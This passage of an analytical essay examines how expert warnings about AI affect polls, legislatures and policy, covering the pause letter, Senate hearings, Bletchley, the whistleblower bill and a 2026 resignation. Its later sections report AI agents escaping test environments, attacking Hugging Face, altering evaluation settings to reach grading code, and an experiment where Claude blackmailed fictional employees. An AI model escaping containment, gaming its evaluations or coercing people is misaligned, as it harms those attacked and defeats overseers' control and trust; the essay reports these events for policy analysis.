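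The big increase came before September, and the polls found no further rise after that. If each poll had interviewed 1,000 people at random, sampling error alone would mean the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about six points to a rise of about two. The comparison is evidence against a large jump in this kind of concern after September, but it can't rule out a small one.

Comparing the two polls also can't isolate the effect of the warnings. Between them came the attack on Hugging Face, months of argument over data centers, and improvements in AI products. Some of these could have raised concern while others lowered it, leaving the total unchanged. No part of the country was shielded from the news, so there was no control group. The poll question is also about daily life, whereas Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction mainly affect beliefs about catastrophe. A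 warning might have made people more afraid of losing control of AI without changing how they feel about using it to write email.

Comparing answers to differently worded questions is even riskier. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, support for government oversight of AI ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the institute described the oversight, so a change of wording alone could look like a 19-point rise in support.

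A pollster could learn more by questioning the same people before and after a warning and recording who had heard it, although people who follow AI news differ from those who don't. A survey already under way when a warning appears would also help, because the pollster could compare people who answered the day before with those who answered the day after. The Annenberg center has questioned more than 1,200 people twice, but its second round ended in July, too early to capture the effect of September's warnings.

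## How a warning reaches a legislature's agenda

A warning that barely changes public opinion can still reach lawmakers, because they read open letters, meet executives and choose the witnesses at their hearings. But they learn of far more problems than they have time to address. Political scientists have studied for decades why a legislature takes up one problem and ignores another that looks just as serious.

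The best-known account is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on 247 interviews with people who worked on US health and transportation policy in the late 1970s. Kingdon observed that officials live with many bad conditions without treating them as problems. A sudden worsening in a statistic, a disaster, or complaints about an existing program can convince them that they should act. They then need a proposal, and they usually choose from several that specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups have been refining for years. The politics also have to be favorable, which depends on the public mood, organized interests and who holds office.

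Problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, and someone can bring them together. Some windows open on schedule, as when Congress takes up its annual defense bill, and others open after a disaster or an election. They may close within months, so people with proposals have to be ready. Two days after the November 2026 elections, a tech coalition called on the next Congress, with its new Democratic majority, to set AI safety standards, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026).

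In Kingdon's terms, most expert warnings supply only a problem. The pause letter of March 2023 also proposed a six-month halt to training, but no government had an agency that could enforce the halt, and none wanted to create one.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines focusing events, which are sudden, harmful events that draw public and official attention to a problem. Congress had argued over liability for oil spills for well over a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Birkland found that a disaster has more effect when an organized group is ready to explain it and propose a remedy. For example, a community of scientists and engineers pressed for new policy after each earthquake, but there was much less of a community to do so after hurricanes.

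The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a focusing event for some lawmakers. Within weeks, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI systems to a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. But Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires the public and officials to learn of the event at about the same time, and most people in Engagious's dial tests that summer had never heard of the attack.

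Attention also fades. In a 1972 essay on environmental politics, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which experts worry about a problem before the public notices it. An alarming event then makes the public eager to solve the problem, but people gradually lose interest after they learn how much the solution would cost. Downs added that agencies and programs created during the period of enthusiasm often survive it, so a short burst of attention can have lasting effects.

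Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) why policy can stay the same for decades and then change abruptly. A small group of officials and companies often controls policy on a subject for as long as outsiders think well of that subject. For about two decades after the Second World War, American nuclear policy was controlled by a commission and a congressional committee that favored the industry. Critics of nuclear power then took their case to courts, states and other committees, and the two bodies lost that control. Legislatures can follow only a few subjects closely, so they tend to ignore bad news about any other subject until they suddenly give it a great deal of attention. If this theory is right, people who warn about AI have reason to keep trying after years of failure, and to try California's legislature if Congress ignores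 them.

### What would show that a warning had influence

If a committee holds a hearing two months after researchers publish a warning, the timing is only weak evidence that the warning prompted it, because committees hold hearings for many reasons. A citation by the chair in the official record is better evidence, although politicians also cite experts to support decisions they have already made. A proposal copied from the warning is better still, especially if it has an unusual detail that lawmakers are unlikely to have thought of themselves. Even then, we have to judge what would have happened without the warning, since someone else might have been about to suggest the same thing.

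The main rival explanation for official interest in AI in 2023, as for public concern, is the release of ChatGPT a few months before the pause letter. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that members of Congress introduced 181 AI-related bills in 2023, up from 88 in 2022. State legislators introduced 191, an increase of 440%. Both the warnings and ChatGPT could have caused these increases, but interest was already growing before either. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) found that mentions of AI in the congressional record more than tripled between the 2017–2018 and 2019–2020 Congresses.

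The content of the official response can help show whether lawmakers were reacting to ChatGPT alone or also to the warnings, which timing can't settle. If ChatGPT alone had alarmed them, we would expect them to focus on problems it had visibly caused or seemed about to cause, such as fake text and images, cheating, lost jobs and the use of people's data. If the warnings mattered, we would expect some lawmakers to discuss loss of control over AI and to propose rules for the most powerful models.

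By this test, the warnings had little effect on the states in 2023. Of the 191 bills, 14 became law. Hatz and colleagues describe laws on police use of AI, profiling, and deepfakes in political advertising, and laws that set up groups to study AI. The pause letter would have added little to the case for any of these. The responses of national governments and the European Parliament were more mixed.

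### Brussels answers the pause letter

Twelve members of the European Parliament replied to the pause letter in April 2023, less than a month after it appeared, with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). All were working on the EU's AI Act, and they included the Parliament's two lead negotiators on it, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei. They shared some of the letter's concerns and accepted its core message that powerful AI needed serious political attention, but they disagreed with its "more alarmist statements" and did not endorse a pause. They promised rules for foundation models, the general-purpose systems that developers adapt to many tasks, and asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to call a world summit.

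This reply meets the tests of timing and citation as clearly as any document from the period, but it is much weaker evidence that the letter changed the law. The members wrote that the public's new access to powerful AI and AI's rapid improvement had prompted them to rethink their work, and they mentioned the letter only after that. EU governments had also agreed in December 2022, before the letter, that the act should cover general-purpose AI in some form. Tudorache told Fox News that the call for a pause was "unnecessarily alarmist" but "another signal" that the issue needed attention.

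According to The Jerusalem Post, Max Tegmark, whose institute had organized the letter, said he was delighted with the reply and didn't mind what the members thought of his letter as long as they did the right thing. The letter probably made it easier for the members to defend rules they were already inclined to write, and the final act contains obligations for the most capable models.

### The Senate hears from Altman, then meets in private

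Sam Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. He said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and he proposed a government agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke licenses. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't remember large companies ever coming to Congress to plead for regulation.

Four months after the hearing, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline for a law that would create an independent body to license advanced AI. Altman had asked for licensing, but the senators may not have taken the idea from him. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who testified beside him, had also asked for a new agency, and licensing is already used for medicines and aircraft. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, wanted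 rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself. The senators therefore had conflicting requests from two companies, and they chose the one that was stricter on the most powerful models.

Congress never enacted the outline. In September 2026 the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) counted three AI bills, none of which had a timetable for a vote.

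Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, instead held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023, all closed to the press and the public. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other chief executives came to the first one, along with labor and civil rights leaders. Schumer said afterward that everyone raised a hand when he asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI. Senators could listen but could not question the guests aloud. Hawley stayed away and compared the event to a cocktail party for big technology companies.

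Meeting in private might have let executives speak more frankly about danger, but it also means that outsiders can't check who persuaded whom. A show of hands for regulation in general doesn't commit anyone to a particular rule. The warnings did get onto the program, since one of the last forums dealt with "doomsday scenarios".

In May 2024 Schumer and three other senators published the results of their nine forums. They proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defense. They also noted that nobody agreed on a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and asked committees to find a better one, estimate how likely and how dangerous AGI would be, and develop a policy based on the answers. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote this passage as a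 sign that US policymakers had begun to take AGI seriously. That is true, but after a year of warnings the senators had proposed a specific amount of research spending, while on catastrophic risk they had only asked committees to study the problem and develop a policy.

Wasil and Durgin collected statements in which lawmakers acknowledged extreme risks from AI. In one, Representative Don Beyer said that as long as thoughtful people like Geoffrey Hinton feared the end of humanity, "I don't think we can afford to ignore that". In April 2024 four senators, led by Mitt Romney, cited experts in government, industry and universities when they proposed a framework for extreme AI risks, including biological and nuclear weapons. Because Wasil and Durgin searched only for statements acknowledging such risks, their collection shows that the warnings had reached some lawmakers but not how many.

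### Bletchley and Biden's order

The strongest evidence that a warning influenced a government comes from Britain. In March 2023 its official plan for AI was to rely on existing regulators and pass no new law. On May 24 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement on extinction appeared on May 30, and eight days later Sunak announced a world summit on AI safety. In a speech that October he quoted the statement and said that humanity could lose control of AI completely.

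The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. The United States, China and other governments signed a declaration that warned of misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (quoted in Wasil and Durgin). Britain also set up an institute to test advanced models.

The timing fits, Sunak cited the warning, and the summit focused on the dangers the warnings described. ChatGPT might have led to a British summit on jobs or misinformation, but it is hard to see why it would have led to one about losing control. Sunak also wanted Britain to be a center for the AI industry, and a summit served that aim. He evidently heard the warning privately from the companies as well as publicly from the scientists, which gave executives a chance to influence the response before anyone else had seen it.

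Companies had little to fear from the result, because the declaration bound nobody and they gave the new institute access to their models voluntarily. At the third summit in the series, in Paris in February 2025, 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, but Britain and the United States refused to, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The summits had lost their focus on catastrophe within 15 months but the institute survived, much as Downs would have predicted.

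President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Much of it dealt with privacy, civil rights, jobs and the labeling of AI-generated content, which ChatGPT's popularity could explain. But it also required companies to tell the government about their safety tests on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its definition of a dangerous model included models that could evade human control through deception. That wording plainly came from the debate over loss of control. Biden had other influences too, and his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had become more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is an AI.

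Biden could act within a year of ChatGPT's release because an executive order needs no votes in Congress, but the next president can revoke such an order just as freely. Trump revoked Biden's on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later issued his own order directing agencies to remove barriers to AI. In Kingdon's terms, the politics had changed while the problem and the proposal stayed the same.

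### Who gets to testify

Stanford HAI, a research institute, counted 5 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The jump in 2023 is the kind of burst Baumgartner and Jones describe. By 2025 the count had fallen by less than a quarter from its 2023 level, so the loss of interest that Downs describes had not gone far. Congress passed only 25 laws related to AI between 2016 and 2025, while the states passed 150 in 2025 alone. The state total includes only laws that contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", so the true number is probably higher.

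The mix of witnesses has changed too. The last column of the table covers only 2025.

| Share of witnesses at AI hearings | 2017–18 | 2019–20 | 2021–22 | 2023–24 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 13% | 19% | 28% | 27% | 37% |
| Universities | 26% | 35% | 19% | 25% | 15% |
| Government | 35% | 17% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Other, including nonprofits | 26% | 30% | 28% | 33% | 38% |

Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, which is right only if we exclude the mixed category in the last row. The decline of universities and government matters more. In 2025 about 38 witnesses came from companies, which have products to sell, and about 15 came from universities, which study such products. Stanford HAI suggests an innocent reason, which is that companies now build most of the leading models and so know the most about them.

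Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied what witnesses and senators said at all six hearings on AI oversight that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes, looking for shared assumptions about AI.

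Three assumptions came up repeatedly. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman said future systems might help cure cancer but current ones could not, and at the next hearing Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach argues that senators often dropped witnesses' qualifications in this way. The second assumption was that AI is inevitable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said the genie was out of the bottle. The third was that American companies must lead so that American values prevail over Chinese ones. Leach concludes that these assumptions made strict rules look impossible or unpatriotic, and drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

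The study usefully shows what a company can gain from a hearing without asking for anything. But some of its evidence doesn't support the claim that senators took up ideas from industry. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing, in May 2023, that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, before Dally used the same image at the third, in September. Senator Chris Coons also raised the Chinese Communist Party's values at the first hearing, before the industry witnesses whom Leach quotes on China had testified. Senators had evidently picked up these ideas elsewhere or already believed them.

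Leach also overstates industry's presence. According to the paper, industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but 21 people testified. The paper's own witness list labels eight of them (38%) simply as tech industry. Another five have some present or past connection to the industry, including Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, and former employees who came to criticize their companies. Even 38% is well above industry's 27% share at all AI hearings in that Congress. Leach doesn't report how often each assumption appeared, so readers can't tell how much of the 15 hours the quotations represent.

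Three of the six witnesses at the first two hearings, Marcus, Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the pause letter. Bengio told senators that loss of control could come in as little as a few years. Blumenthal acknowledged at the same hearing that experts wanted a pause, then said, "I don't think it's going to happen". The letter's signers gained a chance to testify and a mention in the official record, but their proposal went no further.

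An invitation to testify is weak evidence of influence, because members of Congress often use questions to make a point. In *C-QUERI*, Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025) collected transcripts of 16,130 hearings on all subjects from about two decades. Their software could correctly guess a questioner's party from the words of the question alone 59% of the time, 8 percentage points better than always guessing the more common party. Its accuracy was over 70% in some committees. In others it was close to chance, and a witness there is more likely to be questioned by a member who wants an answer.

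### What officials believe and what they sign

Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 US local elected officials in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 a year later. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose by 25 points among Republicans, to 68%, and by 9 among Democrats, to 84%. In 2022, officials were evenly divided over whether AI's effects over the rest of the century would be positive or negative. In 2023, 55% expected negative effects and 22% expected positive ones.

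The second survey took place in May and June 2023, after the pause letter and around the time of the statement on extinction. The researchers say they can't rule out other causes, but note that many analysts attribute the surge in regulation to ChatGPT. The officials' specific worries fit the ChatGPT explanation fairly well, since 83% expected more surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. Their greater pessimism about the long term is easier to link to the warnings.

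Despite the support for regulation among these officials, 57% thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% said they did not know enough to make them. State committees that have studied AI also sound less alarmed than the surveys might suggest. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares their reports with academic research on how people use computers, and finds that the committees acknowledged risks but consistently put more emphasis on benefits.

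Campaigners have an obvious reason to brief officials who feel uninformed. Control AI, the campaign group that Miotti runs, has put much of its effort into meeting British legislators one at a time to explain the risk of extinction and ask for their signatures. *The Guardian* reported that by December 2025 more than 100 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. They came from several parties and included a former defense secretary.

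This is an impressive result for a small group, and it suggests that no one had put the argument to many legislators before. But the signers are unusual in having agreed to a meeting. The two houses at Westminster have well over 1,400 members, so even if every signer sat there, they would make up about 7%. The request was also easy for many of them to support, because the governing Labour Party had already promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. When the campaign passed 100 names, the government still had not introduced a bill to keep that promise.

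A backbencher risks almost nothing by signing, while a government that introduces a bill uses up parliamentary time and may lose the goodwill of companies it wants to attract. For now, the signatures show what some legislators believe but not what they will do about it. They could still matter if an opportunity to legislate arises, because a minister who wanted to act would know where to find the first hundred votes.

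### From "Right to Warn" to a whistleblower bill

The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 asked for less than a pause, and it has come closer to producing a law. It followed a dispute over money at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving the company, refused to sign an agreement never to criticize it, even though refusing put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies then published the letter.

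The signers asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to create an anonymous way to report concerns, to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish employees who go public after other channels fail. They explained that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them. Those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct by their employer, and much of what worried the signers was legal.

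Congress noticed quickly. That July, OpenAI insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's agreements, and Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had championed whistleblowers since the 1980s, took up their case. In September 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee devoted its sixth AI hearing to testimony from insiders. The witnesses included William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who had signed the letter, and Helen Toner, who had been on OpenAI's board when it briefly fired Altman in 2023.

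Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, including Grassley, and MeriTalk reported that a Republican and a Democrat would lead a matching bill in the House. The bill would protect private-sector employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal law has used that standard for government employees for decades. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay.

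This is the clearest case of a warning influencing the American agenda. The hearing came three months after the letter, a signer testified, and the bill addresses the gap in the law that the letter described. ChatGPT's popularity can't explain the hearing or the bill, because the public had no way of knowing what departing employees had to sign. The case also fits Kingdon's account closely, since the insiders raised a problem, federal law already contained a tested standard, and Grassley had been looking for such cases for most of his career.

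The bill leaves out the protection that the letter's signers wanted for people who tell the public, though. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* explains that an employee could take a concern to Congress, the Justice Department or a boss. Such a law would help officials learn about a danger, but an employee who told a newspaper might still risk their career.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has also moved slowly for a bill with such broad support. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate sent the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to the health committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 LegisLetter still listed the May 2025 referral as the latest action. That month Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment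 to the annual defense bill, this time covering contractors as well as employees. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

California acted first with SB 53, signed in September 2025, which protects some employees of frontier developers who report dangers. The danger must be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who warned that a legal product might kill ten people would not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed whom the law protects. The final version covers employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who discovered such a risk would have to rely on older laws. Most states protect only reports of lawbreaking,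 though New York is an exception.

Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and told the government. They conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected that person. The employee might have known about a flaw in the test environment weeks before anyone outside the company, and would have had to decide whether to risk a job and perhaps a fortune in shares by giving a warning. Kokotajlo took that risk in 2024, and two years later federal law still did not clearly protect employees who did the same.

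## A resignation and its effect on Congress in autumn 2026

The day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and explained why, a member of Congress called for a special session. In 2024, three months passed between the "Right to Warn" letter and the Senate hearing at which one of its signers testified. Coxon had an advantage over earlier insiders because AI agents had broken out of two companies' tests in the summer of 2026.

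### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when they escaped the environment meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation, not to steal the answers. OpenAI has also said, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, that on July 19 five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

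Anthropic had a similar problem. According to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), the two companies announced about a week apart that their models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Both paused some evaluations while they added safeguards.

Amodei acknowledged that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He was more worried that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and that some sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

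Until the attack on Hugging Face in July, the evidence for loss of control had come mostly from staged experiments, such as the one in which Claude blackmailed fictional employees, and critics could call those entrapment. Nobody staged the attack, but it still fell well short of a bid for power, since OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task and they were apparently trying to get a good score. Even so, people who warned that companies could lose control of their AI could now point to a case in which one had, at least for a while.

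### What Coxon said and what he gave up

On the evening of September 8, Coxon, then 27, announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over.

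The posts had more than 100 million views by the next day. According to the technology blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, they had 169 million by September 13, 28 times as many views as when Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in 2024. The AP overstated this when it wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, because one person can account for several views.

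News reports disagreed about what Coxon's job had been. He wrote that he had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI doing pretraining research, which helps to make models more capable, and he is the best source on his own job. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) instead calls him a former safety researcher.

The three years also cover Coxon's time at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for just four months, so he must have spent most of the three years at OpenAI.

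Both details affect how much weight Coxon's warning deserves. A pretraining researcher knows how fast models are improving but may know less about safety testing than the people who do it. Four months is a short time to judge a company. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners in its oversight. He also thought that Anthropic's employees sometimes used an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify pushing ahead.

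Coxon did not expose any hidden misconduct, so he wasn't a whistleblower in the usual sense, although Mills's headline calls him one. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that the safety work is real but inadequate under so much competitive pressure. Researchers see the dangers and carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. Coxon did not think private companies should make that decision alone, and he said he was leaving the industry.

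Leaving cost Coxon money because Anthropic's employees don't own any of their shares until they have stayed six months, and he left two months too early. He would have owned his first shares in early November, shortly before Anthropic's stock began trading on the 19th. He couldn't have known that date, but Anthropic had announced its draft registration in June. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills.

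This is a costly signal, since someone who wanted to profit from Anthropic's reputation would have waited until November, though we don't know how many shares Coxon gave up. He still has equity in OpenAI and could in theory gain by embarrassing Anthropic, but he accused both companies, and the slowdown he wanted would have limited OpenAI too.

### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. Some accounts merged this period with Coxon's shorter one, "by the end of the decade". Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years. Paddo quotes Amodei as saying,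 "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

Hubinger's reply is better evidence about Anthropic's safety work than Coxon's posts, because he is in charge of part of that work. It was also awkward for him to say this ten weeks before his employer sold shares to the public. His 10% is still a personal judgment, and two colleagues agreeing in public doesn't show what thousands of others think. But their agreement is itself evidence for Coxon's main claim that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone.

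Doubts about Coxon soon followed. On September 10 the conservative site Townhall wrote in the headline of *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026) that the story had become "a Lot More Complicated". The AP mentioned the familiar suspicion that such warnings are promotion. Coxon's short stay at Anthropic is a fair reason to discount what he said about its culture. The claim that he was advertising is much weaker, because he had quit and no longer had anything to sell.

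### Congress responds within the week

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action by the morning of September 11. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sanders argued that "the very people building this technology" admit that it could threaten humanity.

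Others promoted bills they already had. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, pushed his AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to give people a way to slow or shut down an AI system. His Republican cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, sounded much calmer, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for deliberate and prudent policymaking.

Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Lieu had privately suggested one to the House Democratic leaders. Some members objected that a new panel would intrude on existing committees, but most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support and a decent chance. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to pursue it if his party won the majority. Two days later he publicly urged lawmakers to "act urgently" on AI, ABC News reported.

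The ranking Democrat on one committee, speaking on condition of anonymity, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker added that people who came with such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a select committee, because it would be "a waste" to have their own staff learn so much about AI when the new panel could do that work.

This is only one anonymous opinion, but it shows two weaknesses in the apparent enthusiasm. A warning can be too alarming to persuade the people who have to act on it, and some supporters of a select committee may want one so they can leave the subject to someone else. A ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party on a committee, usually becomes its chair when that party takes control. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, so this skeptic may soon decide which bills get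 a hearing.

On September 11 Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, circulated a letter asking House Speaker Mike Johnson to recall the House immediately and keep it in session until Congress had advanced "meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards". Lieu, Lori Trahan and George Whitesides, all Democrats, had signed by that afternoon, according to Solender (2026), in *Scoop*. Liccardo said two bills deserved a debate, the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. The latter is a proposal by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte for national rules on new AI models. He imagined future children reading a history called "Why Congress Slept", a play on the title of John F. Kennedy's book about Britain's failure to prepare for the Second World War.

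Johnson had little time to act. The House was due back on Monday, September 14, for one week before a recess that would run until November 9, after the elections. He planned a vote that week on a bill to stop data centers from driving up Americans' energy costs. He gave no sign of planning a vote on AI safety, and his spokesperson didn't comment on the letter.

Many Democrats already spoke of AI as an issue for 2027. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, thought the problem was simple compared with the national debt, because "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated". Within days it was clear that part of the industry did not want to be regulated.

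### Amodei's plan and the industry's answers

Amodei published his call for pacing on Saturday, September 12, four days after Coxon's posts. He described three steps that did not have to happen in strict order. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law hindered this. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance could be verified.

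The resignation does not seem to have prompted the essay. Amodei did not name Coxon among his reasons for changing his mind, and METR's staff had already been working inside Anthropic since August 12, so the idea of letting outsiders in came before Coxon left. The uproar may still have affected when Amodei published. Coxon welcomed the essay on ABC the next day as "a substantial step" toward the slowdown he wanted.

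Sam Altman agreed with the essay within hours. Elon Musk reposted it and wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details needed work but the direction was correct. OpenAI had taken a similar position days earlier, when its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements and for international work on when development "should slow or stop".

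The executives agreed on a direction but not on who should be in charge. Huamani reports that Hassabis had proposed a standards body, probably funded by the industry, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge a model, and suggested giving competitors a week or two to look for problems in it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft liked the idea of embedded evaluators but did not want "a handful of entities" to control the process. So a lawmaker who wanted to give the industry what it asked for would still have had to choose among a government regulator, an industry body and a system in which companies inspect each other's models.

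Two executives opposed the idea. Mark Zuckerberg argued that Meta and its rivals already had enough reason to be careful because they faced "significant liability" for harm. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to nearly all AI developers, said market forces were enough and that "we don't need any new laws". Both positions suit the companies' interests, since Meta was trying to catch up with the leading developers and slower AI development could reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

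### Trump's reaction and the White House accord

President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on September 14, the Associated Press reported. The House returned that day for its last week before the elections. Any Republican who wanted a vote on AI safety that week would have been defying both the Speaker and the president.

The administration gave its own response two weeks later, on September 29, when Trump met executives including Musk, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", according to webindia123's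 *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026).

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The same day, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

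Amodei gave the accord some credit, writing that it had advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, the first and least demanding of his three steps. The accord did not limit how fast anyone could develop AI, and a company that broke it would face no legal penalty. Republicans could also cite it when asked what the government had done, which made a law easier to put off. Amodei's third step also made a little progress when the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which he applauded.

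On October 4 Trump announced a federal task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the *Washington Examiner* reported. Less than three weeks earlier, he had called the danger a hoax. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Trump seems to have accepted that AI needs some official attention, but not that it needs a law.

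### The proposals of November 30

The companies tried again on November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. Amodei, who had offered a plan for companies and governments in September, now outlined a statute with five elements. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes it in detail.

| Element | What the law would do |
|---|---|
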